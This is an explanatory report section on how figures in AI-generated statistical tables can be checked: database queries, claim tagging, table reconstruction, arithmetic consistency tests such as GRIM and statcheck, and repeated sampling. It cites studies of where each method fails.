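### When a model writes code to fetch the figures

A model can write a program that requests an official figure from the publisher's database, rather than remembering or reading the figure. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5 and data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. The 30 questions covered subjects such as unemployment, prices and energy. Each named the dataset to use and asked for a single figure, a time series or a ranking.

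The test follows the checking procedure closely. Necula saved copies of the seven datasets on 31 August and calculated the reference answers from them, so later revisions couldn't change the results. The model's programs used Eurostat's live database, and a separate check confirmed that the data they needed still matched the saved copies. An answer counted as correct only if it passed six checks: the program ran, and the dataset, filters, structure, values and unit were all right. (The filters select things like the country, age group and year.)

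The model answered every question three times in each of four settings.

| What the model received | Fully correct | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Question and a description of the dataset | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| The same, with up to three attempts and error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| The same, with up to three attempts but no error messages | 76.7% | 20.7% |

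The dataset description helped most with filters. It listed Eurostat's codes for each category, and the number of answers with wrong filters fell from 39 to 4 out of 90. This supports the argument from the IMF and other statistics bodies that good documentation makes official data easier for AI systems to use.

The benefit of extra attempts is less clear than it looks in the table. The model started with the same prompt in all three settings with a description, so differences between its first attempts must be mostly chance. The first attempt was fully correct 46 times when the model had only one attempt, 55 times when it could retry with error messages and 59 times when it could retry without them. Retries added 14 correct answers with error messages and 10 without, so they account for only about half of the improvement over a single attempt.

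Some of the single-attempt failures were also unrelated to statistics. The test's safety filter rejected 15 programs because they imported "sys", a standard Python module.

Error messages made no difference to the final score because the most important mistakes don't trigger them. For example, a program that requests the total population instead of the labour force still runs without an error. With a description and three attempts, more than a fifth of the programs that ran still gave a wrong answer. With error messages, every program eventually ran, and the 21 remaining failures were nine wrong structures, six wrong units, four wrong values and two wrong filters.

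These errors differ from fabrication. A program that takes its data from Eurostat has little need for invented numbers, and a checker can read the code to see where a figure came from.

Necula also found that a poorly designed check can mark answers wrong when their figures are right. In an earlier run, the instructions didn't tell the model how to label the entries in a ranking or how to write units. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it gave the unit as "CP_MEUR", Eurostat's code, instead of "million euro". Given error messages and three attempts, the model scored 23.4 percentage points lower in that run than with complete instructions, although the underlying figures were often identical to the reference.

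Step 4 of the procedure should therefore treat two names for the same unit as equal, but it should still distinguish percentages from percentage points. A rise in unemployment from 4% to 5% is an increase of one percentage point, or 25%.

Claude Sonnet 5 had its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it could probably do better with it on. Each subject had only 12 or 15 answers per setting, so the difference between 15 out of 15 for labour-market questions with error messages and 7 out of 12 for prices may not mean much.

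### Finding the right series automatically

Necula named the dataset in each question and so did not test whether a system could find the right data, which is a large part of the problem. Devasier and colleagues tested an automatic fact-checker that had to search 434 OECD tables, averaging almost 600,000 rows each. The system picked the table whose description seemed closest to the claim, wrote a database query to extract the figures and judged whether the claim was true.

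The system chose the right table for only 32.2% of the claims it checked and extracted the right data for 18.3%. On claims that people had reviewed, its verdicts were correct 15.5% of the time, or 36.0% when the researchers gave it the right table. Random guessing between true and false would score about 50%, but the system could also answer "not enough information" and did so in more than half of cases. That answer is safer than a wrong verdict, but it leaves most of the checking to a person.

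In *AfriEconQA*, the search retrieved five passages per question. At least one came from the correct report for 95.9% of questions, but the passage with the answer was among them for only 49.8%. World Bank reports repeat the same indicator for different years, countries and scenarios, so many passages are hard for a search system to tell apart. An automatic checker that relies on the same kind of search could retrieve the same wrong passage as the model and confirm the model's mistake.

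The reference answers also need checking. Three reviewers compared 200 of *AfriEconQA*'s answers with the original reports, and a majority judged 189 of them fully correct. Because around 5% of the reference answers contain errors, a model that answered every question correctly could not score 100%.

Newer chatbots with search might do much better than the IMF's test suggests, but no known study has repeated the G7 table on models released in late 2026. The nearest evidence is a broader 2026 test described in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The UK fact-checking charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, though most of the questions weren't about statistics. The answers to many questions were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied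 everywhere.

Such mistakes are harder to trace when an answer omits the details that a checker needs for step 1. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that the reference period or a note about revisions can disappear when a chatbot passes on a figure, and that a discontinued series can keep circulating. In the nowcasting study, Zhao and colleagues found that 56.2% of GPT-5's explanations named a statistical agency, but only 12.1% stated the vintage. Without the vintage, a checker may have to compare a single growth rate with every version the agency has published.

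## Can each number be tied to its source when it is shown?

A checker who starts with a finished table has to work out where every figure came from. Some systems record each figure's source while the model is answering, so that software can check the figure, or fetch it straight from a database, before the reader sees it. This can stop a model from inventing or miscopying a number, but it can't ensure that the number answers the question. Few of these systems have published failure rates.

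### Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, written by a World Bank researcher in September 2025, proposes checking each figure at the moment of display. The model still writes the answer, but a separate program decides which figures to mark as verified. It works in four steps:

1. The application looks up data for the question. Each value comes back as a "claim", which is a record with an identifier, an indicator, a country or other entity, a date, the value, its unit, and details such as the dataset version.
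2. The model writes its answer and puts each figure in a tag with the identifier of the claim it used.
3. The verifier, a short program with no language model in it, finds that claim and compares the two values under a rule set in advance.
4. The interface shows a mark next to figures that pass and a warning next to figures that fail. Figures without a tag get neither.

A model can't award itself a mark by writing a tick in its answer, because the interface relies only on the comparison.

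The application's developers choose which rules to allow, and the organisation that publishes the data can supply its own. A rule can require an exact match, a match after rounding, or a match after a change of scale, such as thousands. It can also allow a tolerance, but only if the text includes a word such as "about":

|displayed figure − official figure| ≤ the larger of δ and ρ × |official figure|

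Here δ is a fixed allowance and ρ is a proportion. The fixed allowance avoids the problem that percentage tolerances have with growth rates close to zero.

The paper's demonstration uses a query for the Philippines' GDP growth in 2024. The World Bank's database returned 5.69201612823412, with the identifier 0328. The model wrote 5.69% and attached the right identifier. Because the demonstration used the exact-match rule, the interface put a warning next to the model's figure, although it was correct to two decimal places. The table applies other rules to the same official value.

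| Displayed figure | Rule | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5.69% | Exact match | Warning |
| 5.69% | Rounded to two decimals | Verified |
| 6% | Rounded to a whole number | Verified |
| 6.4% | Rounded to a whole number | Verified |
| 5.9% | Within 5%, with "about" | Warning, because "about" is missing |
| about 5.9% | Within 5%, with "about" | Verified |
| 5.69%, no tag | Any | No mark |

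In the 6.4% row, the rounding rule accepts a wrong figure because it rounds both 6.4 and 5.692 to 6 before comparing them. Rounding only the official value and comparing it with the figure as displayed would accept 6% and reject 6.4%. The scale rule, as written, also lets 150 match 150,000 even without the word "thousand", so it could pass scale errors like Llama 3.3 70B's.

The method also doesn't check the words around a number. In the demonstration, the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, although nothing in the retrieved record marked the figure as a projection. The figure would also have passed if the model had attached claim 0328 to a sentence about Vietnam. The paper says its guarantee covers only the match between a number and a claim, and warns that readers may take the mark to mean more.

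The paper proves that the verifier follows its own rules, but it doesn't measure how often models tag their figures. It reports only that early experiments suggest "reasonable recall". The tagging rate matters because a correct figure without a tag looks the same as an invented one.

The method doesn't yet cover calculated figures either, such as an average over five years. That could leave many legitimate numbers unmarked, such as the rounded figures and differences that Cao and colleagues found in financial summaries.

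### StatGPT and other database queries

With Proof-Carrying Numbers, the model writes the figure and a program checks it. Alternatively, the model can write a query and let the database supply the figure. Google combined the two approaches in DataGemma, released in September 2024. It trained a version of its Gemma 2 model to write a question for Data Commons, Google's collection of public statistics, next to each statistic in an answer. Software then looked up the official value. Google reported that this raised the accuracy of the figures from between 5% and 17% to about 58%.

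Tebrake and colleagues found that ChatGPT got at most 34% of a G7 growth table right. They describe StatGPT as a system in which the model never generates the statistic. StatGPT turns a question into a structured query for a statistical agency's database, which returns the published values. A query for US unemployment over the last five years has to specify a dataset, a country, an indicator, a frequency and a period. Queries follow SDMX, an international standard for describing and exchanging statistics, so the same method can work with any agency that supports the standard.

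A public preview of StatGPT opened in June 2026. Global Trusted Data Commons' *GTDC Portal User Guide*, which predates the preview, describes a chat page that returns a table and a chart with a link to the source. Users can see the processing steps and when the dataset was last updated, change the filters, and download the data. The visible filters help users catch mistakes. In the guide's US unemployment example, they run from January 2020 to December 2025, so a user who wanted five years of data could see that the range covers six and change it.

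When more than one dataset fits, StatGPT asks the user to choose. In the guide's example, a user requests Japan's government debt in 2023. StatGPT offers the government debt figures in the *World Economic Outlook*, which it recommends for a general overview, or "detailed portfolio investment in government debt securities". A user who picks the second option must then specify the countries where Japan holds the investments. That dataset therefore seems to cover other governments' debt owned by Japanese investors, not the debt of Japan's government, so its figures could all be exact without answering the user's question.

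Tebrake's 2025 slides say there will be "no hallucinations" because a database executes the query, and the IMF's summary of the 2026 paper says that users get the exact published figures "every time". These claims are plausible for copying figures, but they don't cover the choice of series. They may not cover every figure in an answer either, because StatGPT's published code also includes tools for searching publications and the web, and figures found that way don't come from a statistical query.

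StatGPT has no known accuracy rate. EPAM, the software company that built it with the IMF, reports that more than 100 people from statistical organisations evaluated version 2.0 on eight public datasets. The most comparable measured rate is from Necula's Eurostat test, where more than a fifth of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer even in the best settings. StatGPT might do better because it can prompt the user to clarify an unclear request.

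Other statistical bodies are working on similar tools:

- India's statistics ministry released a connector in February 2026 that lets AI tools query seven of its statistical products, including the labour force survey and the consumer price index, according to Business Today's *National Statistics Office unveils MCP to plug official data directly into AI* (2026).
- FedScoop describes a demonstration of a US Census Bureau connector in Claude. The chatbot gave a county's population along with a confidence interval, which is the kind of detail that chatbots often omit.
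- A paper for the IAOS (2026) conference on official statistics describes a project by the company Cantabular in which the model only translates questions into queries. An established statistical system does all the calculations and applies the rules that protect people's confidentiality.

### Rebuilding a table from known tables

Both approaches need a system set up to track sources. A table copied from an ordinary chatbot has no identifiers or queries to check. *Finding Support for Tabular LLM Outputs* (Fan, Shraga and Miller, 2024) tested whether software could rebuild such a table from a large collection of existing tables.

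The method needs a column that identifies each row, such as company names. The software searches the collection for tables that share values with the generated table, lines up the overlapping columns, and combines the tables it found to reproduce as much of the generated table as possible. It leaves blank any cells it can't reproduce. Each remaining cell gets a support score, the number of tables that contain the same value for the same row label. For a cell without support, the software suggests the value with the highest score.

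The paper's opening example is a GPT-3.5-generated table of employees at US technology companies in 2021. It gives Google's workforce as 7% white, 24% Asian and 51% Black. A table in the collection has 51% white, 24% Asian and 7% Black, so the model swapped two of the numbers. A search for the numbers alone would have found all three, but matching them by row and column exposes the error.

The sources also show that Amazon's figures are international and Microsoft's cover only the US, which the generated table doesn't mention. But the method's third correction, which replaces Jeff Bezos with Andy Jassy as Amazon's chief executive, is questionable because Bezos held the job until July 2021.

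In a controlled test, Fan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 combine tables from a standard database benchmark. No row in the four resulting tables had support for every value. They then asked the model to correct its own tables using the same source data, which made two of them much worse. In one, the number of supported values per row fell from nine to between two and four.

They also used about 540,000 Wikipedia tables to check tables that another model, Mixtral, had written for a different benchmark. The results below are for the three tables with the most support.

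| Generated table | Values with support | After suggested replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Criminology | 46% | 64% |
| Sports | 36% | 58% |
| Climatology | 29% | 57% |

The method requires exact matches, so it counts a rounded number or a different spelling as unsupported. It also counts a true value as unsupported if none of the Wikipedia tables contain it. The result therefore doesn't establish that Mixtral fabricated more than half of the values.

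Support can also be misleading. In the criminology table, the software suggested changing a victim's race for "incident 35" because another table had a different value for that row label. Unless both tables describe the same incident, which seems unlikely for a table written by a model, the matching label is no reason to change the value. Fan and colleagues also warn that an error can score highly because many tables repeat it. The experiment with 50,000 invented statistics described in the previous section shows how easily that can happen.

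### Correct figures for the wrong company

*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested a research prototype that answers questions about companies. The researchers asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, for the current share prices of ten large US companies, with and without a live quote in the prompt.

| | Average error | Answers within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the quote | 210% | 0 of 10 |
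| With the quote | 0.00% | 10 of 10 |

Two companies account for most of the 210% average error. The model gave $3,400 for Amazon, which was trading at about $254, and $1,630 for Alphabet, which was trading at about $323. Both answers match prices from before the companies split their shares, so the model probably reproduced old prices. The average error for the other eight companies was about 57%.

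A model's training data cannot include today's share price, and copying one number from a prompt is easy. The sample is also too small to establish a low failure rate, since a model that failed one time in ten would still have about a 35% chance of copying all ten prices correctly. The test does show that even a weak model can use a figure in the prompt instead of guessing.

The full prototype handles calculated figures, which Proof-Carrying Numbers leaves for future work. It does the arithmetic in Python and rejects any draft containing a number that isn't in the results. This is a sensible precaution for a small model. Mistral-7B got only 29 of 100 financial calculations right on its own, while GPT-5 got 49 of 50 right.

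But the number check missed a much more basic error. In November 2026, the researchers asked the prototype how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. It reported revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6% from the previous quarter. Both figures passed the check, but they came from a sample file about AMD, another chip company. An answer about Alphabet used the same file and also passed. An unfinished part of the software caused both errors, so two wrong answers out of two isn't a meaningful failure rate. But the errors show that a number can pass a source check even when the source is about something else.

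Rajpurohit and colleagues then measured how well two kinds of check catch a bad source. They took passages from company filings and raised or lowered the figure that answered each question by 18% or 27%. One check looked for the model's answer in the altered passage given to the model, and the other looked for it in the original filing. Nearly all the answers were wrong, so a good check should have flagged nearly all of them.

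| Model | Questions | Flagged using the altered passage | Flagged using the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 35% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 40 | 68% | 90% |

Checking answers against the original passage still missed 23% of Mistral-7B's errors. The check accepts any number that appears in the passage, so it misses errors where the model picks a real figure that belongs to something else. This 23% is the closest available measurement of how often a wrong figure passes because it is correctly quoted.

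The rates are rough, because Mistral-7B answered only half of the questions correctly even with unaltered passages. The researchers acknowledge that the rates are also optimistic, because their check was given the right passage. Devasier and colleagues' automatic fact-checker, which had to search for its evidence, chose the right table for only about a third of claims.

### Missing caveats and missing data

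A figure can match its source but appear without information the reader needs, such as the reference period, revision notes, notes on method or even the publisher's name. The OECD therefore considers the quality of the whole chain between a statistics office and the user, not only of the figure.

Revisions and withdrawals are especially hard to pass on, because an AI system doesn't automatically detect that a source has changed. The OECD cites an experiment on research articles, not statistics, in which Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction.

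A tag can carry some of this context if developers include it. Proof-Carrying Numbers allows each claim to include the dataset version, but its sample code keeps only the country, date, value and indicator, and omits the version and unit. A reader could then see a verified growth rate without knowing whether it was the first published figure or a revised one.

None of these methods can verify a figure that isn't in the data they use, and that data can be incomplete even for wealthy countries. In October 2025, StatGPT had no connection to the UK's main statistical databases, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, although the UK already offered data in the format that StatGPT uses. The British researchers who had tested chatbots on 1973 GDP growth recommended connecting StatGPT to those databases.

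When a database has no value for a cell, a system that only runs queries can leave it blank, but a chatbot that can also answer from memory may fill it in. Proof-Carrying Numbers would show that figure without a verification mark, so in a table with 50 verified cells and six invented ones, the reader would have to notice which six had no mark.

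## What can be caught without looking anything up?

Someone who has only the finished table can still check whether its numbers agree with one another, for example by adding up a column or recomputing the result of a statistical test. These checks are good at finding one wrong number in an otherwise correct table, but they can't catch invented numbers that are consistent with one another. Asking the model the same question several times catches some of those, but not the ones it repeats every time.

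### Row and column totals

Suppose a model breaks down Arden's electricity generation in 2023 by source and quarter, in terawatt-hours. It writes 6.4 for hydro in the second quarter, but the true figure is 4.6.

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Stated total | Actual sum | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 6.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Hydro | 3.4 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 15.2 | 17.0 | +1.8 |
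| Wind | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Stated total | 11.8 | 10.4 | 9.3 | 11.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 0 |
| Actual sum | 11.8 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 11.5 | 43.0 | | |
| Discrepancy | 0 | +1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

Only the hydro row and the second-quarter column don't add up to their totals, and both sums are 1.8 too high. If there is only one error, it must be in the cell where they cross, and subtracting 1.8 from that cell gives the right figure.

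The size of a discrepancy can also suggest its cause. Swapping two neighbouring digits *a* and *b* changes a number by 9 × (*a* − *b*), in units of the lower digit's place. Here the difference is 18 tenths, or 9 × 2, which fits a swap of 4 and 6. If one digit is wrong, the discrepancy has a single nonzero digit, such as 300 or 0.05. In old printed tables of US election results, Zhou and Snyder (2026, *TableVision*) found that 36 of 45 discrepancies with two or more digits had only one nonzero digit, compared with about four expected by chance.

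A table with totals in only one direction gives much weaker protection. Any single wrong number still shows up, but two numbers can swap places in a column without changing its total. One of the typists in Zhou and Snyder's tests moved six figures by a row, and the column still added up. The GPT-3.5 table that swapped the white and Black shares of Google's workforce would also have passed. With totals in both directions, swapping two unequal numbers in a column leaves two rows that don't match their totals. An error that escapes both sets of totals must change at least four cells, unless the totals are wrong too.

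Zhou and Snyder measured how well column totals reveal errors when an AI model copies a table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 transcribed three poorly scanned pages of Iowa's 1888 election returns, in which 61 columns could be checked because all their rows and their total were on the same page. Fifty-one columns added up, and every figure in them was correct. Of the ten that didn't, eight contained a misread figure and two were accurate copies of columns that didn't add up in the original book. The check therefore caught every misread column among the 61. The reference figures came from another Claude model's reading of the pages, and the researchers checked them against the same printed totals, so an error that left a sum intact could have gone unnoticed.

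Of 934 Wisconsin columns that had passed the check, 933 had sums that matched official county results. This is good evidence that the totals were right, but weaker evidence about the individual cells.

The fact that a column adds up is much weaker evidence that it is correct when most of the numbers are wrong. Claude put 99.2% of the figures on the Iowa pages in the right cell, while older open-source text-recognition programs, in their reported settings, got no column on those pages entirely right. Across all the settings tested, 23 of the older programs' columns happened to add up, and all 23 were wrong.

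### Differences caused by rounding

Genuine tables often fail to add up exactly because the publisher rounded each number separately. If figures are rounded to the nearest unit *u*, each one is off by at most *u*/2. The sum of *n* rounded parts is therefore off by at most *n* × *u*/2, and rounding the total can add another *u*/2. This gives the largest difference that rounding can explain:

|sum of parts − stated total| ≤ (*n* + 1) × *u*/2

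If four quarters and their total are all rounded to 0.1, rounding can make the sum of the quarters differ from the stated total by at most 0.25. Suppose gas generation was really 6.14, 4.24, 4.04 and 5.74. The rounded quarters add up to 20.0, but the true total is 20.16, which rounds to 20.2. The table would be correct despite the difference of 0.2. Rounding can't explain the difference of 1.8 in the hydro row.

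This limit is generous for long columns. With 50 parts rounded to 0.1, it is 2.55, but rounding errors mostly cancel out. If they are independent, the typical difference (its standard deviation) is about

*u* × √((*n* + 1)/12)

or 0.21 in this case. A difference of 1.0 is therefore possible but very unlikely to come from rounding alone. A checker could treat such a difference as a reason to look more closely, and anything above 2.55 as a definite inconsistency. Subtotals help because they split a long column into shorter ones with tighter limits.

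### Totals that don't have to add up

Some official figures don't add up even before rounding. The most important case is chain-linked GDP, which many countries, including the US and the UK, use to measure economic growth after inflation. Statisticians calculate each year's growth using the previous year's prices, then multiply the yearly growth rates together. Because the prices that determine each component's weight change every year, the sum of the components can increasingly differ from the total.

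A hypothetical economy produces only food and electronics, worth 50 each in year 1. The quantity and price of food never change. The quantity of electronics doubles every year while their price halves, so spending on each stays at 50.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Electronics | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Sum of components | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Chain-linked total | 100 | 150 | 225 |

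Electronics make up half of spending at the start of each period, so total growth is half of 0% plus half of 100%, or 50% a year. Two years of 50% growth take the total from 100 to 225. The components add up to 250, although every number in the table is correct.

A checker who didn't know this would reject a genuine table. If a model made the components sum to 225, the table would look more consistent but contain at least one wrong number. GDP in current prices doesn't have this problem, so the checker needs to know which kind of figure the table contains before adding up the components.

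### Growth rates, shares and possible ranges

A table that gives both levels and growth rates contains the same information twice. Arden's generation rose from 41.2 in 2022 to 43.0 in 2023, an increase of 4.4%. Since both levels are rounded, the true rate could be anything from 4.1% to 4.6%, so a stated rate of 5.4% would be inconsistent with the levels. This check would also have caught the error in GPT-5's GDP nowcast, which paired a forecast of growth with a level below the starting figure.

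Comparing neighbouring years can also reveal unit errors. Corvia's generation would have had to rise more than a thousandfold in a year to go from 112.6 gigawatt-hours in 2022 to 118.4 terawatt-hours in 2023.

Percentage shares should add up to 100, within a rounding allowance of *n* × *u*/2 for *n* shares rounded to the nearest *u*. The allowance covers only the shares because the total is exact. Three equal shares rounded to whole numbers add up to 99, and rounding seven shares to whole numbers can put the sum off by up to three points. The rule doesn't apply when categories overlap, as in a survey that lets people choose several answers.

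Other limits follow from what a number means. A count can't be negative, an average can't be higher than the maximum, and a part normally can't exceed the whole. In one Wisconsin county, Zhou and Snyder found a candidate with 77 votes in a single city but a printed total of 64 for the entire county. At least one of the two figures had to be wrong, which was clear without adding up the other rows.

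Some rules link one column to another. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) tested two programs that generate artificial census records, in which each level of education should have the same code number throughout. One program broke this rule in 61% of its 32,561 rows and the other in 0.009%, or about three rows. Someone reading 100 random rows would have about a 1% chance of seeing one of those three, while a program that checks every row would find them immediately. The records were not meant to describe real people, so these rates don't show how often chatbots make such errors.

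The same figure may also appear in several tables of a long report, and the copies should match. Finding the copies is harder than comparing them, because a report with 2,000 figures has almost two million possible pairs, and two tables may describe the same quantity in different words. In *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking*, Pang, Cao and colleagues (2025) therefore use a fast filter to find likely pairs and a language model to decide which of them refer to the same quantity.

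### Catch rates and false alarms in financial statements

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how many errors arithmetic checks catch. Panda took the accounts of 43 large US companies and created 1,942 faulty versions by changing one figure at a time by 0.5% to 20%. A program then checked 15 accounting relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity.

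The program caught 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms. The absence of false alarms was guaranteed, because Panda had chosen relationships that held exactly in the original accounts. Results varied greatly by type of error:

| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Figures that should match between statements | 100% |
| Sums within a statement | 31.0% |
| One figure changed by a set percentage | 32.0% |
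| Changes from one year to the next | 14.2% |

When Panda added 15 rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. Some of the added rules were false for incomplete data. For instance, one treated capital expenditure as the only investment cash flow because the data left out acquisitions and other items.

With a tolerance of 0.01%, the size of an error made almost no difference, because the program caught any change that affected one of its 15 relationships and missed the rest. The catch rate fell to 38.6% when the tolerance was widened to 1%, and to 21.5% at 5%.

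Panda also asked 14 language models to find inconsistencies in 43 correct and 62 faulty sets of accounts, using a checklist of relationships. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, classified all 105 correctly. Seven models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, called every set faulty, so their perfect catch rates don't show that they could tell faulty accounts from correct ones. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 had flagged a real difference that wasn't an error. For example, it added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and flagged the mismatch with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference consisted of assets that the simplified accounts didn't list.

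The checklist probably contributed to these mistakes, since it presented some incomplete sums as if they should match. Claude Sonnet 4's score was also too high, because some altered figures had stray decimals that the originals lacked. When Panda rounded them, the model's catch rate fell to 79%.

A person inserted each of these errors into otherwise consistent accounts. No known study has measured how many errors such checks catch in tables that models write from memory. In those tables, several figures may be wrong at once, and the model may have calculated the totals from the wrong figures.

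### The GRIM test

The average of a given number of whole numbers can take only certain values. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, used this to check published psychology papers. In their invented example, 28 people rate their belief that pigs can fly on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reported average is 5.19. The 28 answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers could have produced 5.19.

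For a mean *M* reported to *D* decimal places and a sample of *N* people, the total *S* must be a whole number that satisfies:

(*M* − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) × *N* ≤ *S* < (*M* + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) × *N*

In the example, *S* would have to be between 145.18 and 145.46, and there is no whole number in that range.

The test is strongest for small samples. With 28 people, the possible averages between 5 and 6 are 5, 5 + 1/28, 5 + 2/28 and so on, up to 5 + 27/28. These 28 values all remain different after rounding to two decimals, but there are 100 possible two-decimal endings, from .00 to .99. If every ending is equally likely, an invented average has a 28% chance of passing. For a sample of *N* people, where *N* is under 100, about *N* in 100 invented averages pass. From 100 people upwards, essentially all of them do.

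Several averages from the same sample provide more evidence. With 75 people, one wrong average has a 75% chance of passing, but six independent ones have only a 0.75⁶, or 17.8%, chance of all passing. The test also works for percentages in larger samples, because a percentage with one decimal place, such as 29.1%, is a proportion with three, 0.291. Brown and Heathers point out that 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, since 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%. Chatbots often produce tables of survey results, so the percentage version of the test may be more useful for checking them.

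Averages reported by people often fail the test. Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and could apply the test to 71, of which 36 contained at least one impossible average. They obtained the data for nine articles and confirmed at least one reporting error in each. A failed test is therefore good evidence of a mistake, but poor evidence that an AI model, or anyone else, made up the number.

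The GRIM test can raise false alarms when its assumptions don't hold. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists several causes, including ages recorded with decimals and samples in which some people didn't answer. In one dispute, critics treated each score as a single whole-number rating when it was the average of two or three. The correct denominator was two or three times the number of participants, so some averages that had seemed impossible were possible. A missing zero can also change the result. An average of 3.4 from 16 people passes if the writer rounded to one decimal, but fails if it was 3.40 with the zero dropped.

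### Recomputing p-values

A program called statcheck applies the same idea to statistical tests. Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, which measures how large an effect is relative to its uncertainty; the degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the sample size; and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The first two determine the p-value. According to LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018), the program converts an article to plain text, finds results written in the standard psychology format and recalculates each p-value.

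Suppose a paper reports a t-test with 28 degrees of freedom, a test statistic of 2.20 and a p-value of 0.01. For a two-sided test, the p-value should be about 0.036, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but recomputing the p-value doesn't show which. For a one-sided test, it would be half that, or 0.018, so an automated check must account for the type of test to avoid false alarms.

In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985-2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value. These papers predate modern chatbots, so they provide a human baseline. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) point out in *TAB-AUDIT* that neither GRIM nor statcheck was designed for papers that an AI model has invented from start to finish.

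### Asking the same question several times

Arithmetic checks only work on numbers that are related to each other. To check an isolated figure, a user can ask the model again and see whether the answer changes. Some figures varied from run to run in both the Federal Reserve and the Market Research Society tests, which suggests that the model was partly guessing.

One common way to measure the disagreement is to group equivalent answers and calculate the entropy of the groups:

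H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose someone asks a model ten times for Belmar's generation in 2023, when the official figure is 8.1.

| Ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 8.1 ten times | 0 |
| 8.1 six times, 7.9 twice, 8.4 twice | 0.95 |
| Ten different figures | 2.30 |
| 8.9 ten times | 0 |

The answers in the last row all agree, but they are all wrong. Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are, so a model that alternates between 8.1 and 8.2 scores the same as one that alternates between 8.1 and 81. For numbers, it makes sense to measure the spread as well.

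The entropy method can fail to detect wrong answers that a model gives consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked open models trivia and science questions and took 15 extra samples of each answer. They called an error self-consistent if all the samples agreed with it. They scored each detection method by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the entropy method scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

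Much of that contrast follows from the definition, because the researchers selected the second group for having no disagreement to detect. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models on the science questions, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this continues in newer models, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of their errors.

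*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) avoids the circularity by sorting false answers by their apparent source rather than by how often the model repeats them. Disagreement among five samples per question separated false answers from true ones with a score of about 0.84 when the false answers had little connection to what the model had learned about the subject, but only about 0.62 when they rested on familiar associations. An old population figure that appears on thousands of websites would probably belong to the second kind, since the model may recall it as reliably as a current one. A model that always gives the same typical unemployment rate for rural counties could also look certain when it is guessing.

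Changing the wording of the question makes the test stricter. Ganesh and Shokri (*Rethinking Hallucinations*, 2026) measured consistency across different prompts and found more than 50% inconsistency on a medical benchmark. They conclude that detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness. Each repeat also needs a separate conversation, because otherwise the model can copy its earlier answer, as ChatGPT may have done in the IMF's test.

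A second model can help catch errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Agreement would still be weak evidence that an official statistic is correct if both models had learned the same outdated figure. Disagreement doesn't prove fabrication either, since one model may give the first published value and the other the revised one.

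### Invented numbers that add up

The table of Arden's electricity has 20 numbers, but the 12 cells for individual sources and quarters determine all eight totals. A model could invent those 12 cells, add them up and pass every row and column check. It could also make every figure 30% too high, giving Arden 55.9 terawatt-hours instead of 43.0. The shares would still add up to 100%, and the growth rates would still be right if the figures for earlier years were also 30% too high. GRIM has the same weakness, because a model that invents 28 individual ratings and averages them correctly will always produce a possible average.

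This isn't difficult for a model that can run code, since the code can do the adding. Software can also make a table consistent afterwards. In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026), language models propose rules that link the columns of a dataset, and a program then adjusts artificial records until they satisfy every retained rule that it can check and repair. According to the paper, this establishes consistency, not correctness. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) makes a similar point about text, where many false statements don't contradict anything else in the answer.

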